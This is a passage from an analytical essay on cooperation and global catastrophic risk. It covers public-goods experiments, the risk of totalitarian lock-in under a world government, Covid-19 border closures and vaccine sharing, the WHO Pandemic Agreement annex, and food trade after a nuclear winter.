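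Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani measured how much subgroups draw contributions away from the larger group (*Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, 2025). They put 1,026 people into groups of six called "Allshire", each with two subgroups of three. In each of 20 rounds, every player had one coin to keep or invest. If at least four of the six invested in Allshire, each of the six received two coins. In some groups, players could instead invest in their subgroup, and if at least two of its three members did, each of the three received two coins.

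Players invested in Allshire 68.1% of the time without the local option and 44.7% of the time with it, and the share of rounds in which Allshire reached its target fell from 71.4% to 43.2%. People kept their coins about as often either way, so the local option mainly redirected their generosity. Local investment also grew as the game went on, much as Fabiano and Caleiro would expect, even though the subgroups were only labels on a screen.

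But the change was fairly easy to reverse. When Pilgrim and colleagues raised the reward for success in Allshire from 2 coins to 2.5, global investment recovered to 60.7%, even though the subgroups were still there and nothing had been banned.

Fabiano and Caleiro suggest punishing favouritism. *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* (Kitakaji and Inaba, 2026) reports an experiment on punishment with 120 people. A point given locally returned 2/3 of a point to each of three people, while a point given globally returned 1/2 to each of six, so local giving returned more to the giver and global giving returned more in total. Without punishment, players gave 21.0% of their points globally and 26.4% locally, and kept the rest. When they could spend one point to take three from another player, global giving rose to 43.8%.

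However, some groups became more local, possibly because players disagreed about what deserved punishment. Kitakaji and Inaba cite an earlier experiment by Otten and colleagues in which punishment failed unless players had first practised on a simpler game. Players who could punish also ended up no richer on average, because the punishments used up the gains from extra cooperation. Countries disagree much more deeply than six strangers about how much people owe to foreigners, so rewarding global cooperation seems more promising than punishing local loyalty.

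### Whether tolerant groups must lose

Fabiano and Caleiro's second argument, headed "Altruism requires bloodshed", is that a group without hostility to outsiders has no reason to defend itself, so any hostile group that remains, however small, can take over. They say a tolerant group that meets a parochial one "loses every time, no matter how powerful".

Choi and Bowles's simulation gives this result. If a group of only philanthropists meets a group of only warriors, war is certain and the warriors kill all the philanthropists. But this follows from the assumption that philanthropists never fight, even when attacked. Real people can be friendly to peaceful strangers and still resist an invasion. The countries that defeated Nazi Germany did not have to match its hatred of foreigners.

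If philanthropists fought only when attacked, a group of them would have as many defenders as a group of warriors, and evenly matched groups do not go to war in the simulation. The philanthropists would still lose ground to traders in their own group, who enjoy the shared benefits without contributing to them. Selfish insiders are therefore the harder problem for global altruism, and a common enemy would deal with them only by killing groups that had too many.

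Fabiano and Caleiro come close to this conclusion. They say people may have evolved to cooperate through aggression towards outsiders or towards cheats, and that the second is more compatible with global cooperation. They also want to be more lenient towards tolerant altruists whom hostile outsiders are likely to punish anyway.

Fabiano and Caleiro fear that an increasingly gentle society would find all aggression disgusting, refuse to punish anyone, and die out. Rewarding altruists, and giving larger rewards to those threatened by hostile groups, might avoid this. They compare that approach to Britain and America sending France extra resources in the Second World War instead of fighting the Nazis, which they suspect would have failed.

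The fear seems exaggerated. Very peaceful countries still have police and prisons, and most of their citizens support them without enjoying violence. A more plausible risk is that a peaceful world would neglect its defences because it had not needed them for a long time.

In his more hopeful 2021 thesis, Caleiro acknowledges that many accounts of altruism attribute cooperation within groups to conflict between them, but he proposes to spread altruism more widely by combining evolutionary and technological "nudges". One of his headings joins the title of the earlier essay to the phrase "kicking the ladder". The phrase suits his argument because even if people reached their present level of altruism by fighting, they may not need to keep fighting to stay there.

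### A danger in place of an enemy

In 1987 President Reagan told the United Nations that an alien invasion would quickly make people forget their differences. An asteroid or a pandemic might do the same without giving people an enemy to hate. But an enemy is often easier to organise against, because people can identify it and may be able to estimate how large an army they need.

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether a shared danger is enough to make people cooperate. They gave €40 to each student in groups of six. Over ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 per round into a common fund. If the group raised €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none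 at 10%.

Self-interest explains much of this pattern. A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. A student who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep €4 on average at a 90% risk, €20 at 50%, and €36 at 10%. Still, half of the groups failed at the 90% risk, where success would have left everyone much better off. Many existential risks are well below 10% in any one year, so a selfish person has even less reason to contribute to reducing them.

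In later experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, groups usually avoided catastrophe when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute, but nearly always failed when the required amount could lie anywhere in a wide range. Uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe made little difference.

Global altruism helps most when the threshold for avoiding disaster is uncertain. Suppose that avoiding a disaster is worth 20 to each player. If the group is one unit short of a known threshold, a player who adds that unit gives up 1 and gains 20. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 units, one more unit reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 0.2 to the player who adds it. A selfish player would lose by contributing, but a player who cared equally about a hundred people would again value the unit at 20.

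People also rarely share a danger equally. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (Merhej, Melo and colleagues, 2022) simulated 200 players who learned from experience, half of them at higher risk than the rest. Cooperation fell as the gap in risk grew, because high-risk players did not increase their contributions enough to make up for the drop among low-risk players. Unequal risk is also why Lerner doubts that the people of Yakutsk would pay to stop global warming.

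Some protection works only if enough people take part. A network for detecting epidemics, for example, is of little use with one member. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) modelled this with groups of five in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*. Defectors contribute nothing and raise the risk of a disaster that harms everyone. Ordinary cooperators contribute to a public good. Protectors contribute too, and give up an extra amount, k, of their payoff for a defence that works only if at least two of the five are protectors. When it works, it shields defectors as well.

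Being a protector is better than being an ordinary cooperator when

LωΨ > k,

where L is the loss in a disaster and ω is the share of the risk that the defence removes. Ψ is the chance that one more protector makes the difference between the defence working and not working, weighted by the risk of disaster. If almost nobody else is a protector, Ψ is close to zero. The first protector pays for a defence that doesn't work, and inventing a better one does not help.

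With the paper's standard figures and a defence that removes 90% of the risk, protectors among defectors die out if they start as less than about 8% of the population. If they start as somewhat more, they grow to about half and stay there. They don't take over, because there is less risk to protect against as defectors become rare. If the defence removes less than about 53% of the risk, protectors can't last among defectors at all.

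The model assumes that people meet at random and that successful behaviour spreads by itself. Real people can talk to each other and agree to start together. A small community in which protectors already know each other might also reach the quorum while protectors are still rare worldwide. But the model shows that a serious danger and an excellent defence may not be enough to start cooperation, even when they could sustain it.

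Altruists could be the first protectors, since they may be willing to contribute before anyone else joins. Selfish countries could also go first if none of them had to contribute until enough had promised to. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered, had ratified it.

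## Whether a world authority would be more dangerous than the risks it prevents

A treaty that takes effect only after enough countries ratify it may come too late. An authority that could compel every country to take part would solve this problem, but if it turned bad, nobody outside it could remove it. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that people who want a world government to handle catastrophic risks could easily help bring about something worse.

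Bryan Caplan makes his argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Most dictators only want people to obey, but totalitarian rulers want to remake human nature, so they use far more terror than they need to stay in power. Totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, about 65 million of them in Maoist China. None of the major regimes stayed totalitarian for very long, and Caplan wanted to know whether this was luck.

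### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Nazi Germany ended because it lost a war. Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy, since he had no serious opponents at home. That may overstate his security, because German officers nearly killed him with a bomb in July 1944, though he was already losing the war by then.

Stalin and Mao ruled for life, but their successors did not share their zeal. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and killed far fewer people. Later Soviet leaders silenced public criticism of the party's past, but they were running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and in 1985 they chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms escalated, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping took over soon after Mao died in 1976 and began moving towards a market economy.

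Caplan thinks communist systems changed because new leaders refused to keep sacrificing so many lives and so much wealth. He points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good, so the systems' failures don't explain the change.

They lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials knew this best, since they were the most likely to travel. A regime can keep its officials from learning this by closing its borders, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and its neighbours may become strong enough to overthrow it. A totalitarian regime therefore has to choose between exposing its future leaders to the outside world and falling behind.

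North Korea has survived longer than Caplan's argument would suggest. It has already outlasted the Soviet Union, and now that it has nuclear weapons, trying to remove it would be risky for its far richer neighbours.

### A regime with nothing outside it

A totalitarian government of the whole world could stagnate without falling behind, its officials would have no better country to compare with their own, and no foreign army could defeat it. A handful of totalitarian states might be almost as stable. In George Orwell's *1984*, three equally miserable ones share the world. The main danger to this arrangement would be a province that broke away, became freer and made the rest look bad.

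A world regime would still need to find loyal successors, but Caplan expects technology could solve this problem too. He doesn't think better surveillance would make much difference, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He worries more about technology that could stop a secret sceptic from rising to the top. Brain scans or genetic tests could keep sceptics out of the party, and a leader who never aged would not need a successor.

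Caplan admits that technology has sometimes helped people oppose totalitarian governments. Photocopiers and fax machines, for instance, helped people behind the Iron Curtain to organise. He would let individuals use the new technologies freely while watching governments closely. Parents choosing their children's genes would want many different traits, whereas a government might want everyone to be docile.

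He gives his own estimates of the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None; everything he knows | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
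| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan calls this guesswork, and he has very few cases to go on. He counts the entire collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. The figures do make his views easier to check, though. If the number of countries could only hold steady or fall to one, they would imply about a one in five chance of a single world state, because

0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 5%.

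The number could also fall to three or to thirty, so the chance that he implicitly gives to a world state is probably lower.

### What the lifespans of dictatorships can show

Ordinary dictatorships usually don't last long. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, with a median lifespan of 14 years. About 13% of military regimes fell each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. But more than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy, so countries stayed undemocratic for much longer, with a median of 23 or 28 years depending on how researchers define democracy.

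Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found in *When Dictators Die* that a dictator's death rarely frees a country. Between 1946 and 2012, 79 dictators died in office. In 87% of these cases, the regime was still intact through the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a summary of the research. Even where power centres on one person, the regime survives about 80% of the time, according to an interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023).

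These figures need not contradict Caplan's claim that succession is the great weakness of totalitarian regimes, because they measure whether the same party stays in power, not how many people it kills. By this measure, the Soviet regime survived Stalin's death and the Chinese regime survived Mao's. But a leader's death can make a regime much less murderous without ending it.

None of this reveals how long a world regime would last. If it had the same 2% chance of falling each year as a monarchy, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be

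0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000017,

or about one in 600 million. But suppose that having no rivals made it ten times safer. At 0.2% a year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 13.5%. All 280 regimes had neighbours, so the data can't tell us which figure is closer.

Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* describes a study of 324 premodern states over five millennia. *The vulnerability of aging states* reports that their risk of ending rose during the first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed some to last for millennia. So a regime does not necessarily become more fragile after its first two centuries.

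A computer model in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* gives more reason to hope that a world government would not last for ever. About 30% of the simulated states collapsed from within, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires had few rivals capable of invading them, but they all collapsed internally and did not last as long as their lack of rivals would suggest. The model assumes that farming societies eventually run out of positions for their elites, which brings the state down. A modern world government might not have this problem, but people who expect it to last for ever should explain what would protect it from internal quarrels.

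### A well-meaning mistake

A world authority could also do permanent harm without being cruel. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, defines lock-in as civilisation entering a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. According to the paper, lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, partly because advanced AI might be able to enforce a constitution indefinitely.

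The paper argues against Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if nearly all possible futures are either very good or almost worthless, but the paper argues that their value varies much more than that. A dictator who ruled for ever could create anything from a hell to a paradise, depending on what he wanted. People might also divide the resources of space among groups with very different values, some of which would use their share far better than others.

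To show how Bostrom's rule could go wrong, the paper describes a hypothetical case in which small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make society less diverse and more authoritarian, which would lower the value of the future by 5% at all later times.

Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and K the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it. With 0 for the world as it is and 1 for the world government, the change in expected value is

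(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

If an ordinary future is worth 100, this comes to

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

The world government makes humanity safer, but not by enough to be worth having. It would need to reduce extinction risk by more than five percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the words "at all later times", because a small mistake that nobody can undo is much worse than a large one that lasts for centuries. If people corrected the mistake after a thousand years and the Earth stayed habitable for a billion, the loss would be about 0.000005% of the future's value, and the world government would be an excellent idea.

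Well-meaning people sometimes make their mistakes hard to undo. The American Constitution of 1787 stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and forbade amending that clause before then. A world constitution might protect such a clause with no end date. Mistakes about facts could last too. In 1930, a world safety authority might well have required every refrigerator to use CFCs, which were later found to damage the ozone layer.

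*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major international laws should expire unless governments renew them. This is sensible protection against laws that survive only because nobody gets round to changing them, but it is much weaker against rulers who control the vote on renewal.

### Who should judge the risk

Fear of extinction is also a strong excuse for seizing power. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to threats with emergency powers that they then keep. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the act became a basis for lasting surveillance. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

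Emergency powers may not save lives. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had more deaths, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. But badly prepared governments may have used more of these powers, so the powers didn't necessarily cause the deaths.

Cremer and Kemp particularly object to Bostrom's proposal for global policing. They see little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the armed forces, technology firms and powerful states that would run the policing often create the dangers themselves.

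Some writers want ordinary citizens to deliberate over proposals for reducing existential risk and approve them before governments act. They argue that everyone has a stake in humanity's future and that a varied group will judge such hard questions better than a few experts. They also expect voters to reject schemes that would sacrifice large numbers of living people for a speculative benefit. They cite citizens' assemblies that have recommended far-reaching action on climate change as evidence that citizens take big dangers seriously.

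An assembly that hears from the same few experts may share their mistakes. Voters are also better at protecting themselves than at protecting people who don't exist yet. If most of the world voted for a permanent authority, the decision would be democratic, but the voters' grandchildren might have no way to reverse it. Democratic approval is therefore a good safeguard against reckless schemes, but the right to vote again later matters at least as much.

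### Dividing the power

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might prevent totalitarianism better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, and that the danger was that it might later become totalitarian. Supporters of a world federation answer that nobody could take over if its powers were divided between separate bodies.

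Deudney has developed this reply furthest. In *Bounding Power*, he argues that security means avoiding both anarchy, in which no authority restrains states, and hierarchy, in which one authority controls everyone. In an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), he says a world government does not have to be a world state. Countries could bind one another through increasingly strong agreements, while keeping fewer nuclear weapons and making them slower to use.

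For example, a global agency could hold part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons and release them only under agreed conditions. It could prevent a launch but not order one by itself. This answers much of Caplan's objection, because a body that can only block actions has few ways to oppress people.

*The Philadelphian system* (2009) calls this arrangement between anarchy and hierarchy "negarchy", and uses the American Union from 1787 to 1861 as a historical example. But the Union ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people, and its divided powers had made it harder for the federal government to stop southern states from tyrannising the people they enslaved. A world federation would need to restrain its member states as well as its central government.

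Campbell Craig of Cardiff University doubts that mutual restraint would be enough. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, he argues that only a world state with a monopoly on the weapons of war could reliably end the nuclear danger. Bombs are small and easy to hide, so a country will not give up its own unless it is certain that everyone else has done the same.

He supports this with an early attempt to create a single-purpose body. In March 1946 American officials completed a plan for an international agency that would control atomic energy and gradually take over America's atomic materials and facilities. The American military chiefs thought even a 99% guarantee against Soviet cheating was too weak. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present a revised plan, said America would share nothing until full inspections were in place. He also wanted the Security Council to be able to punish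 violators without a veto. Stalin had no intention of submitting to an agency that Americans would largely run, and the plan had failed by the end of the year.

A body with only one job can still be powerful. The World Health Organization needed only modest powers to help eradicate smallpox because countries wanted the disease gone, but an agency to stop countries from building atomic bombs would have needed inspectors everywhere and the force to deal with cheats.

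Craig thinks Deudney's order would in practice be an American one, which Russia and China would reject. But he recognises that a world state would meet the same resistance if a single country dominated it. Deudney's approach has the advantage that it can begin with small steps. For example, slowing down missile launches makes an accidental war less likely even if nobody disarms. Deudney himself is not very hopeful, though. He once expected the use of nuclear weapons to shock countries into reform, and now fears that it would lead to another arms race.

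### Tyranny in a divided world

Even if nobody creates a world authority, one country might conquer all the others. Caplan's figure of 0.1% leaves this danger out because it assumes that the number of countries doesn't fall. His 25% for a world with one country includes worlds that a tyrant has conquered. The gap between the two figures therefore exaggerates how much danger a voluntary union would add.

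Caplan doesn't think conquest is very likely. Bostrom raised the possibility that a country might use a technological breakthrough to conquer the others, and Caplan replied that modern communications would let them catch up too quickly. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb supports his view, since it lasted only four years. Deudney adds that nuclear weapons have made it easier for countries to destroy one another but much harder to conquer one another. This protection depends on countries' ability to retaliate, which advanced AI might change.

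A tyrant could secure permanent power in stages. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who secures ten years in office, uses them to gain another twenty, and by then has the technology to stay for good. A federation that prevented the first conquest could reduce the risk of lock-in. A fair comparison should therefore subtract the risk of tyranny that a world authority removes from the risk it adds.

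### Comparing the dangers

Let r be the risk of catastrophe that a world authority removes, C the loss from a catastrophe, t the risk of lock-in that the authority adds, and L the loss from lock-in. The authority is worth having only if

r × C > t × L.

Suppose that extinction would be a loss of 100 and permanent tyranny a loss of 80, since some people would still find happiness under tyranny. Suppose also that the authority lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by one. It then prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2 and adds an expected loss of 0.01 × 80 = 0.8, so it is worthwhile. These values are invented, and the table shows what happens when they change one at a time.

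| Change to the example | Gain | Cost | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Tyranny is as bad as extinction | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Tyranny is three times as bad as extinction | 2 | 3 | No |
| The authority removes only half a point of extinction risk | 0.5 | 0.8 | No |
| The authority adds three points of tyranny risk | 2 | 2.4 | No |
| It also has a 50% chance of fixing in place a mistake that costs 5 | 2 | 3.3 | No |

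The answer is the same whether tyranny is slightly better than extinction or exactly as bad. It changes if t rises above 2.5 points or r falls below 0.8. With everything else unchanged, tyranny would have to be more than twice as bad as extinction to reverse it. Caplan does suggest that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and anyone who imagines a world of constant torture could reasonably agree.

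The last row is the most troubling for supporters of a benevolent world government. A likely mistake that loses only a twentieth of the future's value weakens their case more than the small chance of tyranny does.

The two risks may also last for different lengths of time. Suppose the authority removes two points of extinction risk this century and none afterwards, because people then find other protections. If it also adds half a point of tyranny risk in every century it exists, and that is as bad as 0.4 points of extinction risk, the added risk cancels the benefit after five centuries, and an authority that lasts longer does more harm than good.

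A tyranny might also be worse at preventing other disasters. Its officials would be afraid to report bad news, and Caplan gives the example of Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But totalitarian governments can be very effective once they take a danger seriously, as the speed of Stalin's atomic bomb programme showed.

Even if Caplan's estimates are right, a world government could still be worth the risk. They imply that it would add about 25 percentage points to the risk of a thousand-year tyranny. At Ord's rate, existential risk would total 84% over a thousand years. Someone who thought such a tyranny as bad as extinction should therefore accept a world government that cut existential risk from 84% to below about 59%. If existential risk without a world government were only 10%, even eliminating it would not make up for the added risk of tyranny.

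## Separating in an emergency and reuniting afterwards

A union that could break up whenever it became dangerous would pose much less risk of lock-in than a permanent one. Fabiano and Caleiro suggest something like this as a remedy for correlated risk. Each person would carry an emergency survival strategy. When people sensed an existential catastrophe, they would start favouring their own groups and becoming less alike. The essay compares this to an ant colony producing more queens when it senses danger. The groups would merge again once the risk had fallen.

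Fabiano and Caleiro admit that this sounds like science fiction and fall back on a more modest rule. Whenever people merge their groups or become more alike, they should make sure they can still separate. This rule is much easier to defend, but Fabiano and Caleiro end the essay by saying that none of their solutions is satisfactory.

The original proposal combines changes that take very different amounts of time. Connections are the part of unity that people can cut quickly. A government can close its airports in a day, but it can't give its people different immune systems, crops or software that fast, so this variety has to exist before the disaster.

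Switching off concern for other groups would also be a mistake. If a pandemic made everyone more loyal to their own group, countries with a vaccine would be less willing to share it. A better version of the proposal would break some connections without changing how people feel about one another.

### Keeping a disease out

In November 1918 a ship from Auckland brought influenza to Western Samoa, then under New Zealand's rule, and about a fifth of the population died. American Samoa, a short voyage away, enforced a strict quarantine and had no deaths from influenza. The people of the two territories were closely related and lived similarly, so the quarantine probably explains most of the difference.

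Many more countries had the chance to try this during Covid-19. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared age-adjusted excess deaths in 193 states in 2020 and 2021. Excess deaths are deaths beyond the number that earlier trends predicted. The 48 island states had 64.8 per 100,000 people, and the rest had 194.3. Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan, which all tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, averaged −2.1, meaning that slightly fewer people died there than expected.

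It is harder to show that closed borders were the reason. Among islands that at some point banned arrivals from every region, those that kept the ban longer tended to have fewer deaths (a correlation of −0.62). Elsewhere the correlation was −0.13. But states that never imposed a full ban had the fewest deaths.

| Excess deaths per 100,000 | Never fully closed | Closed for a shorter time | Closed for a longer time |
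|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 27.5 | 102.8 | 42.3 |
| Other states | 98.0 | 203.9 | 220.6 |

Wealth explains some of this. Of the 30 states with income data that never closed their borders, 18 were in the richest third of the world. Some also had good substitutes for closure. Barbados and Antigua and Barbuda quarantined travellers but never banned all arrivals, and both had fewer deaths than expected. Governments may also have kept their borders shut because their epidemics were bad, which would make closure look worse than it was.

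Honest government is another possible explanation. Boyd and colleagues had a measure of corruption for only 19 of the islands that closed their borders. When they accounted for it, the estimated effect of a longer closure roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant. Nineteen islands are too few to tell whether the closures saved lives or whether competent governments, which also happened to close their borders, saved lives in other ways. Both may be true, since bribery at the border would weaken a quarantine.

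The six Pacific states with the longest border closures all have exactly zero excess deaths in the data, which looks more like an assumption in the underlying estimates than a count. Boyd and colleagues also cite a study that found no evidence in favour of closing international borders, and another, covering 166 countries, in which total closures slowed the virus only for a time.

Slowing a virus for a time can be enough if a vaccine is on the way. New Zealand kept its border fully closed for 709 days, until February 2022, and most New Zealanders were vaccinated before they encountered the virus. Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2024), in *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*, found fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021 and more in 2022 and 2023, after the country stopped trying to eliminate the virus. Many estimates still put the country's excess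 death rate among the lowest in the world.

Closing borders did less economic harm than many people feared. Boyd and colleagues found no consistent link between border closures and economic growth. However, among the richest third of states, those that closed for longest had the weakest growth in both years, so the paper's suggestion that closures may not significantly harm economies seems slightly too optimistic.

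### How much time a border buys

Infections grow exponentially, so a few weeks can make a great difference. Suppose that 10,000 travellers a day arrive in a country, that one in ten million of them is infected at first, and that this share doubles every five days. The expected number of infected arrivals in the first T days is about

m = 0.0067 × (2^(T/5) − 1),

and the chance that at least one has arrived is 1 − e^(−m). If the country closes after 20 days, the chance is about 10%. If it closes after 40 days, the chance is 82%. An island with a tenth as many visitors could wait about 17 days longer for the same risk.

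Boyd and colleagues found no clear relationship between early closure and fewer deaths, but they counted the days from 1 January 2020 for every state, not from its first local case. New Zealand and Taiwan fully closed at about the same time, 20 days after New Zealand's first detected case and 58 days after Taiwan's. By then, Taiwan had been screening and tracing travellers for weeks. An infected traveller doesn't always start an outbreak, and good tracing can stop one that has begun.

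Regions within a country can also separate. Canada's Atlantic provinces restricted travel from the rest of Canada and had long periods without any local cases. In April 2021 Australia and New Zealand opened a quarantine-free "travel bubble", which New Zealand suspended three months later when the virus spread in Australia. Boyd and colleagues recommend planning such zones in advance. These zones allow groups to reunite in stages, starting with the partners they trust most.

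### Sharing vaccines across closed borders

New Zealand's isolation helped largely because companies elsewhere were developing a vaccine that the country could import. If it had cut off trade and scientific contact as well as travel, isolation would have helped much less.

By the end of 2021 nearly half of the world's people had received two vaccine doses, but in many low-income countries fewer than 2% had. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) simulated the pandemic in 152 countries to see what a fairer distribution would have done. In the most generous scenario, countries pooled all vaccines from the start of 2021 and divided them according to how many people in each country were still unvaccinated.

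This would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths by the end of that year, or 13% of the total. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries but risen by 22% in high-income countries, because people there would have waited longer for their doses while going out as much as before.

If the countries that gave up vaccine had also lifted their restrictions more slowly, the world's death rate would have fallen from 133 per 100,000 to 84, or roughly 3.6 million fewer deaths, though some of that reduction would have come from the restrictions. Moore and colleagues conclude that distributing vaccine by need is good for everyone. Their figures support this only if rich countries accept more months of restrictions, so a selfish government might well have refused.

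As a compromise, the pool could have favoured the oldest people everywhere, which would have left rich countries with more doses because their populations are older. Their deaths would have risen by 16% instead of 22%, and deaths in low-income countries would have fallen by 30% instead of 39%. If rich countries had shared only after vaccinating everyone over 40, most of the benefit of sharing would have disappeared, because the virus would already have swept through many of the countries that needed the vaccine.

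The model is weakest in how it handles new variants. It assumes that more infectious variants appear once total infections reach certain levels, so Delta never arises if infections stay below about 35% of humanity. In reality, dangerous mutations arise partly by chance. The model also assumes that poor countries could have delivered the doses and that at least 80% of eligible people would have accepted them. The 1.3 million figure is therefore probably too high, given the clinics and public trust that existed in 2021.

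### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

Rich countries might find it easier to promise to share vaccines before a pandemic, when none of them knows how badly it will need the doses. The Pandemic Agreement is an attempt to get such promises in advance. According to WHO, the World Health Assembly adopted this legally binding treaty on 20 May 2025. Governments have yet to agree on its most important annex. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that they can't put the agreement into effect without it.

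Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of germs that might cause a pandemic, and in return they would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. But a country that shares a genetic sequence gives up its bargaining power months before there is a vaccine to ask for.

Developing countries therefore want drug companies to sign binding contracts. Nearly every regional bloc repeated this demand in September 2026, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). African governments have gone further and proposed a "federated model", in which samples and data would stay with the country or region that collected them. A manufacturer could use them only after accepting that country's terms and signing a benefit-sharing contract with the World Health Organization.

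Some negotiators think manufacturers will get the sequences anyway. Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that having a sequence available somewhere is not the same as having quick and traceable access under agreed rules. "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back," its delegate said. The federated model gives countries a good reason to share, but it could be slow. If a regional office demanded new terms during an outbreak, it would delay everyone by days.

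Progress has also been slow. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the campaign group Third World Network, reports that negotiators were still discussing in September which germs the annex should cover. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that in November governments aimed to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, two years after they adopted the agreement itself.

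### Food after the sun dims

After a nuclear war or a huge eruption, borders matter for a different reason, because food has to cross them.

Trade works well in ordinary times because harvests fail in different places in different years. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026), in *The Largest Crop Production Shocks*, examined records from 1961 to 2023. A typical country lost about 30% of its crops in its worst year, usually to drought. But world production rarely fell by more than 5%, so some countries nearly always had food to sell.

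A loss of sunlight would hit almost everyone at once. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, modelled a war between Russia and the United States in which 4,400 warheads set cities on fire and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. By the end of the second year, croplands worldwide would be 16°C colder on average. The effects could last 10 to 15 years, longer than those of a comparable volcanic eruption, because soot from burning cities rises higher.

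They then calculated that, with no trade and no attempt to adapt, 15% of humanity could receive 2,100 calories a day in the worst month.

| Measures taken | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste; crops diverted from fuel and animal feed | 29% | 52% |
| Also rationing, with people fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Also new sources such as seaweed, greenhouse crops and sugar from wood | 68% | 109% |

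Trade makes a large difference in every row. In the last row, trade allows everybody to be fed, and without it about 2.6 billion of the world's 8 billion people have no food. The table gives upper limits on the number of survivors, not predictions, because it leaves out the blasts themselves, further fighting, hoarding and economic collapse, and assumes that governments do everything well.

The middle row also shows a danger in sharing. If the world pooled its food when it had only 69% of what it needed, and divided it equally, each person would get about 1,450 calories a day, too little for most people to live on for years. Equal shares could kill more people than unequal ones. A country that could just feed itself would therefore have good reason to stay out of the pool, while a country with a surplus could sell or give it away without endangering its own people, as the generous banks did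 in the earlier example. Everyone can safely share everything only when total production passes 100% of what the world needs.

Producing more food would therefore make trade easier to sustain, as well as feed people directly. Rivers and colleagues estimate that technical preparations for the new food sources would cost $30 million to $300 million, which is tiny compared with what is at stake.

Trade might break down even if every government wanted it to continue. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) modelled a war between India and Pakistan that produced 37 million tonnes of soot. Most countries lost at least half of their food imports, mainly because harvests failed in the biggest exporters. In a simulated worldwide collapse of electricity and industry, with a similar fall in wheat yields, most countries lost only a quarter to a half of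 their imports, because the damage was spread more evenly.

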